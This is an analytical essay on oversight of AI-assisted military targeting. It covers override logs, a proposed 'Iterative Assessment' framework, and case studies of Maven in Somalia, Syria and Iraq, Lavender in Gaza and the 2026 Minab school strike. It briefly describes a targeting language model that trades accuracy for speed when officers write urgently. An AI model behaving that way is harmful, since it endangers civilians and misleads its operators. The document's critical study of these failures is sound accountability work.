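A log of overrides is useful but easy to misread. In the worked example, a reviewer who checks every candidate refuses 77 percent of them. The refusal rate falls to 38 percent if the reviewer stops checking half of them, but also if the reviewer keeps checking them all and engineers cut the detector's false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. The number of candidates can help distinguish the two cases, since a better detector would produce far fewer from the same area. Inserting test images into live work would show more directly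 whether reviewers were still paying attention.

Following up strikes can reveal which approvals were wrong, if investigators find out who was there and not just whether the weapon hit. By the same arithmetic, if they examine 30 randomly chosen strikes and find no mistaken targets, up to 10 percent of strikes could still have been mistakes. They also learn nothing about refused candidates unless they investigate a sample of those. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that US assessments after attacks have too few resources, often rely on incomplete data and rarely consider the effect on civilians. Cuts to civilian-harm staff make these investigations harder.

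### Iterative Assessment

Kwik's proposal, Iterative Assessment, would make this monitoring part of deciding whether and how to keep using a system. Legal approval would be provisional, and reviewers would revise it as reports came in. The software would log its inputs and outputs, and units would track civilian harm and share their reports with each other and with headquarters. In the drone example, each platoon sees one mistake and may dismiss it as an accident. Only someone who reads all the reports can see that the victims come from the same local population.

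Commanders must then act without waiting for a full explanation. Kwik would accept responses such as grounding the drones, using them only after other surveillance has found no local civilians, or limiting them to defence in places without civilians. Checking that nobody nearby is wearing the distinctive clothing would not be enough, because at that stage the clothing is only a suspected cause.

Kwik's second example is a language model that advises on targets. Officers under pressure write urgent requests, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. Engineers could tell officers to avoid certain words, but the model might also react to anger or desperation. Kwik therefore recommends withdrawing the model for extensive testing.

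Kwik presents the framework as best practice, not binding law. The duty to respond has a firmer basis. Commanders must already take precautions against foreseeable harm to civilians, and once a failure is known, its recurrence is foreseeable. Continuing to use the system as before would then be unreasonable.

If the duty begins when a commander learns of a failure, an army that never investigates its strikes may never have that duty. Kwik assumes that armies act in good faith, and acknowledges that tracking harm after every attack takes drones and staff away from other work. An army could divert fewer of them by investigating a random sample of strikes, but it would have to fix the sample size in advance so that a busy or embarrassed unit could not reduce it to zero.

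## What happened in Somalia, Syria, Gaza and Iran

Armies seldom publish the kind of investigation Kwik proposes. Outsiders learn about AI-assisted strikes mostly from journalists, monitoring groups and officials who speak anonymously. They report far more about who died and what the records contained than about what the reviewer saw or how long the review took.

### Somalia

Maven's models, first trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, arrived in December 2017 at the country's Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were based. For Shabibi's November 2026 analysis, the monitoring group Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before the models arrived with those in the two years after. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, and the deaths per strike are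 calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike, which one or two very deadly strikes could explain. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones were harmful, chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly a quarter of the time.

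Maven may have caused some of the additional strikes, since the military adopted it to find more targets faster, but the rules also changed. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

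Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. The War Horse, which also used Airwars data, counted 19 strikes in 2016, the year the Obama administration allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops. US Africa Command declared 35 strikes in 2017, most before December. The two-year "before" period mixes strict rules with about eight months of looser ones. Comparing those eight months with 2018 would be fairer, although it would involve few strikes.

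The death counts probably include some weakly supported reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally of the campaign since 2007, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths from reports that Airwars grades as fair or that US forces have confirmed. The November analysis has a minimum of 104 for four years alone, so it seems to use a broader standard. US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths in the entire campaign.

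Shabibi correctly finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but these figures could hardly have shown a reduction, and they don't show that Maven increased harm either. To separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A log of which strikes used AI would have let the military find out whether the detector was contributing to the deaths, though it would not have prevented any of them.

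Human review also failed in Somalia, in a strike with no known AI involvement. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of the 2018 strike, which killed a woman and a child. The investigators found that the unit had followed standard procedures. If so, a reviewer who followed those procedures more closely would have made the same decision, and preventing the deaths would have required different procedures.

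### Maven's accuracy in the field

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Katrina Manson's reporting for Bloomberg in February 2024. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent.

These numbers suggest that the software was less accurate than the soldiers on any single picture. It could still be useful because it can search far more pictures than they can. If their mistakes were unrelated, only about 6 percent of tanks would escape both, but the real figure was probably higher because snow and camouflage hinder people too.

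The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't show how much checking Maven created for reviewers.

Manson's later book, *Project Maven*, gives even lower figures for the first generation of models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they were right less than 30 percent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a similar drop in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can suddenly change the landscape. It also mentions trouble with dense foliage and decoys.

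None of these sources defines accuracy precisely. The oldest figures describe models that developers have since replaced, and none of them measures accuracy in Somalia, where the models had the advantage of local training footage. Still, the figures are consistent with the laboratory results on unfamiliar images, and they support sending every candidate to an analyst when a detector is used somewhere new.

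### Barisha and western Iraq

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most American surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

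The helicopters' fire killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been on their way home with coffee and pumpkin seeds. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated the attack, but never released the results.

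Maven succeeded by the usual measure, since it found a real vehicle that people had overlooked. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake came afterwards, when someone decided that the vehicle was a threat. Neither a heat map over the car nor a more accurate detector would have helped, because the commander needed to know who was inside and where they had come from. Earlier video of the olive press might have shown that, if any had been recorded.

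The commander also had troops on the ground and little time, so waiting was risky too. But the detector created a new kind of decision, because without its alert the car would probably have driven past unnoticed, and no one would have had to judge a vehicle about which the military knew almost nothing. A rule for such cases could require a positive sign of hostility before an attack, so that appearing near a raid is not enough.

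In a later case, it was hard to establish whether AI was involved at all. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer at Central Command, said that month that machine learning had helped to identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

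When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike in 2026, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second statement undermines the first, because the lack of any indication means little if nobody kept a record that could have shown whether AI was used.

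If the car was a valid target, the mistake was failing to notice al-Rawi, a bystander. A second operator watching the wider scene might have seen him, or software that detects people entering the area might have alerted the crew. Either would have helped only if the crew could still have delayed or diverted the weapon.

### Lavender in Gaza

Yuval Abraham described the Lavender software in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

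The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of these names after staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90 percent had been classified correctly. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 of the 37,000 people. That range applies only if the software's threshold stayed the same, and the officers said it changed.

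They also said that Lavender sometimes marked people by mistake, including police officers, civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. Several officers said the main check was to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could not catch mistakes about men, such as male civil-defence workers.

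In the most quoted statement, which Airwars reproduces, one officer said he would spend "20 seconds for each target at this stage" and did dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at twenty seconds each and almost 3,100 hours at five minutes each. But the officer's workload did not obviously require twenty-second reviews, since fifty names a day would take just over four hours at five minutes each. Abraham's sources described pressure from superiors for more targets, and the officer may have had other duties, so a limit on cases per hour would not have been enough unless the army also changed its demands.

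The Israeli army disputed this account in a statement that The Guardian published at the time. The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own directives.

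Part of the disagreement is about words, since the owner of software that combines records and ranks people could call it a database, while a critic could call it a prediction system. The dispute over the review is more substantial, but both accounts can be true, because the army described what analysts must do and the officer described what he did. The words "at this stage" also leave open whether another reviewer looked more closely later. Records of decision times and refusal rates could settle much of this, but the army has not published them.

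There are few independent witnesses, and they chose to speak because they objected to what they had seen. But they gave specific details and described their own conduct, some of it to their discredit. Their account is good evidence that some officers approved names with almost no review, though weaker evidence of how common this was across the army or over the whole war.

An interpretable model would have been more likely to help here than in image analysis, because the inputs were facts about people. Abraham cites a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which gives examples of useful signs, such as changing phones or addresses often. If a reviewer had seen "changed address three times" as a main reason for a score, instead of only the score, they would have recognised that much of Gaza's population had recently fled their homes. But the reasons would not have helped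 a reviewer who looked for 20 seconds and checked only whether the person was male.

Another error came later in the process. The officers described a second program, "Where's Daddy?", that raised an alert when a marked person entered the family home. Sometimes the attack came hours later, after the target had left, and killed the family. The record had been correct earlier that evening but was out of date by the time of the attack. A fresh check just before the attack could have caught the error.

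### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded, and its count includes people at a pharmacy next door. Human Rights Watch counted at least 175 dead. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

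The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline overstates the findings, in which reliance on AI is one of several causes.

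The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, across from a naval base that was apparently the intended target. By 2017, the school seems to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. US databases still listed the site as military.

One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so the correction never reached the people who later prepared the strike. Low priority may help explain why nobody else updated the entry. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles or to China and North Korea.

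The order for a large attack came in the last days of February. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, which had once taken hours. Some personnel at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command had shrunk from ten to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Ten people could have spent five minutes checking each of 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours, but one person could not have finished within the day.

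The New Arab reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, the military ignored repeated warnings, for the sake of "expediency", to verify the old intelligence again, although the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. This seems to conflict with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven raised no flag. Both accounts could be true if one piece of software showed an alert that the data was old and staff expected another to detect that it was wrong, or if different people saw different screens.

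### Human error or reliance on AI

Early official accounts pointed to the data and the people who had failed to update it. By mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). Evidence of outdated intelligence had begun to emerge about a week after the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The New York Times reported on 11 March that investigators also examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. According to the newspaper, Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly.

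Six months later, Bloomberg gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In October, the retired general David Petraeus agreed that AI had helped with the targeting but believed that a person had made the final decision.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) likewise said the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them might have been unable to keep up.

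These explanations conflict less than they seem to. The bad record came from a human failure years earlier, and Maven apparently passed it on. Reviewers who trusted the same database shared the error because they had no independent way to see it. Leaders also chose to rely on the software, set the pace, and cut the staff who might have checked its results.

The sources have their own interests. Officials can deflect blame from commanders by emphasizing the software's role, and Palantir can protect its product by emphasizing the role of the data. Nobody has published the screens, alerts and decision times, so it is still unclear whether the final reviewer looked at an image of the school.

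If the reviewer saw only a military label and coordinates, the approval was mistaken but consistent with the evidence shown. If the reviewer saw a warning and dismissed it, the case is closer to automation bias, although haste would explain it equally well. Some staff made a subtler mistake if they took the lack of a warning from Maven as confirmation that the record was sound.

### What could have stopped the Minab strike

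Most of the safeguards that could have prevented the strike are fairly simple.

| Failure | Safeguard that could have caught it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 correction stayed in a separate system | A link that sends corrections to the main database | Someone still has to accept and apply them |
| The main record called the site military | A reviewer who judges a recent image before seeing the record | Takes a usable image and several minutes per site |
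| Staff ignored warnings about old data | A warning that holds the file until someone adds newer evidence | Senior officers may order exceptions |
| No civilian-harm specialist saw the file | A compulsory review by one | Needs enough specialists for the number of targets |
| Staff expected Maven to find bad data | Practice with planted outdated records | Covers only the faults that trainers think of |

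The recent image would probably have been the most effective of these in the last days before the attack. The evidence at Minab was outdoors, in colours and markings that a person with no special training would recognise, whereas in the earlier example of the barracks a roof could hide who was living there. Better software could also have helped, since a detector trained to find playgrounds might have flagged the site in an image from 2018 or later.

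A display that showed the date of the newest observation beside the word "military" would have been more useful than a heat map or a list of reasons. Those would have helped little, since either could have accurately explained an outdated label.

Palantir's "collateral concern check", which searches around a target for schools and hospitals, was designed to guard against a closely related danger. If anyone ran it before the Minab strike, either it missed the school or its warning did not stop the strike.

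The army could also have postponed the attack on this one site. US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, or about 300 a day after the first day, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. The target was a building and the United States had chosen the starting date, so it is hard to argue that checking this site was not feasible under the duty to verify targets.

### Since the strike

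Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence, look for facts that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. This is close to Lewis and Ilachinski's idea of software that searches for reasons not to strike. These functions might have caught the Minab error if they had access to newer images or to the system that held the 2019 note. If they only compare entries within the main database, they could fail to flag the old record because it was consistent with the other entries.

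The new functions also make it more important to teach staff that data can be wrong even when Maven does not flag it. Personnel who expected Maven to flag bad data before it was designed to do so may rely on it even more now. Central Command could measure this reliance by planting outdated records in exercises, counting how many the software flags and how many reviewers catch without a flag, and checking whether the reviewers' count falls over time.

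In March, within weeks of the strike, the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it long-term status. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. It cites Reuters reporting that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Pausing all use of Maven would therefore have stopped most of the air campaign. A narrower rule could have suspended only strikes on fixed sites whose records were not based on recent observation.

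Outsiders still can't check the Pentagon's conclusions. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck, a US official told the Associated Press (2026), but it had published no findings more than 120 days later. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. But by early July the Pentagon had still not requested the standard intelligence review that would help explain those failures.

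On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

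The delay also matters for other sites. The error at Minab was in a database that staff use for many targets, and the correction was in a second system that may hold other notes nobody has transferred. Central Command could search that system for them before determining how much AI was to blame.
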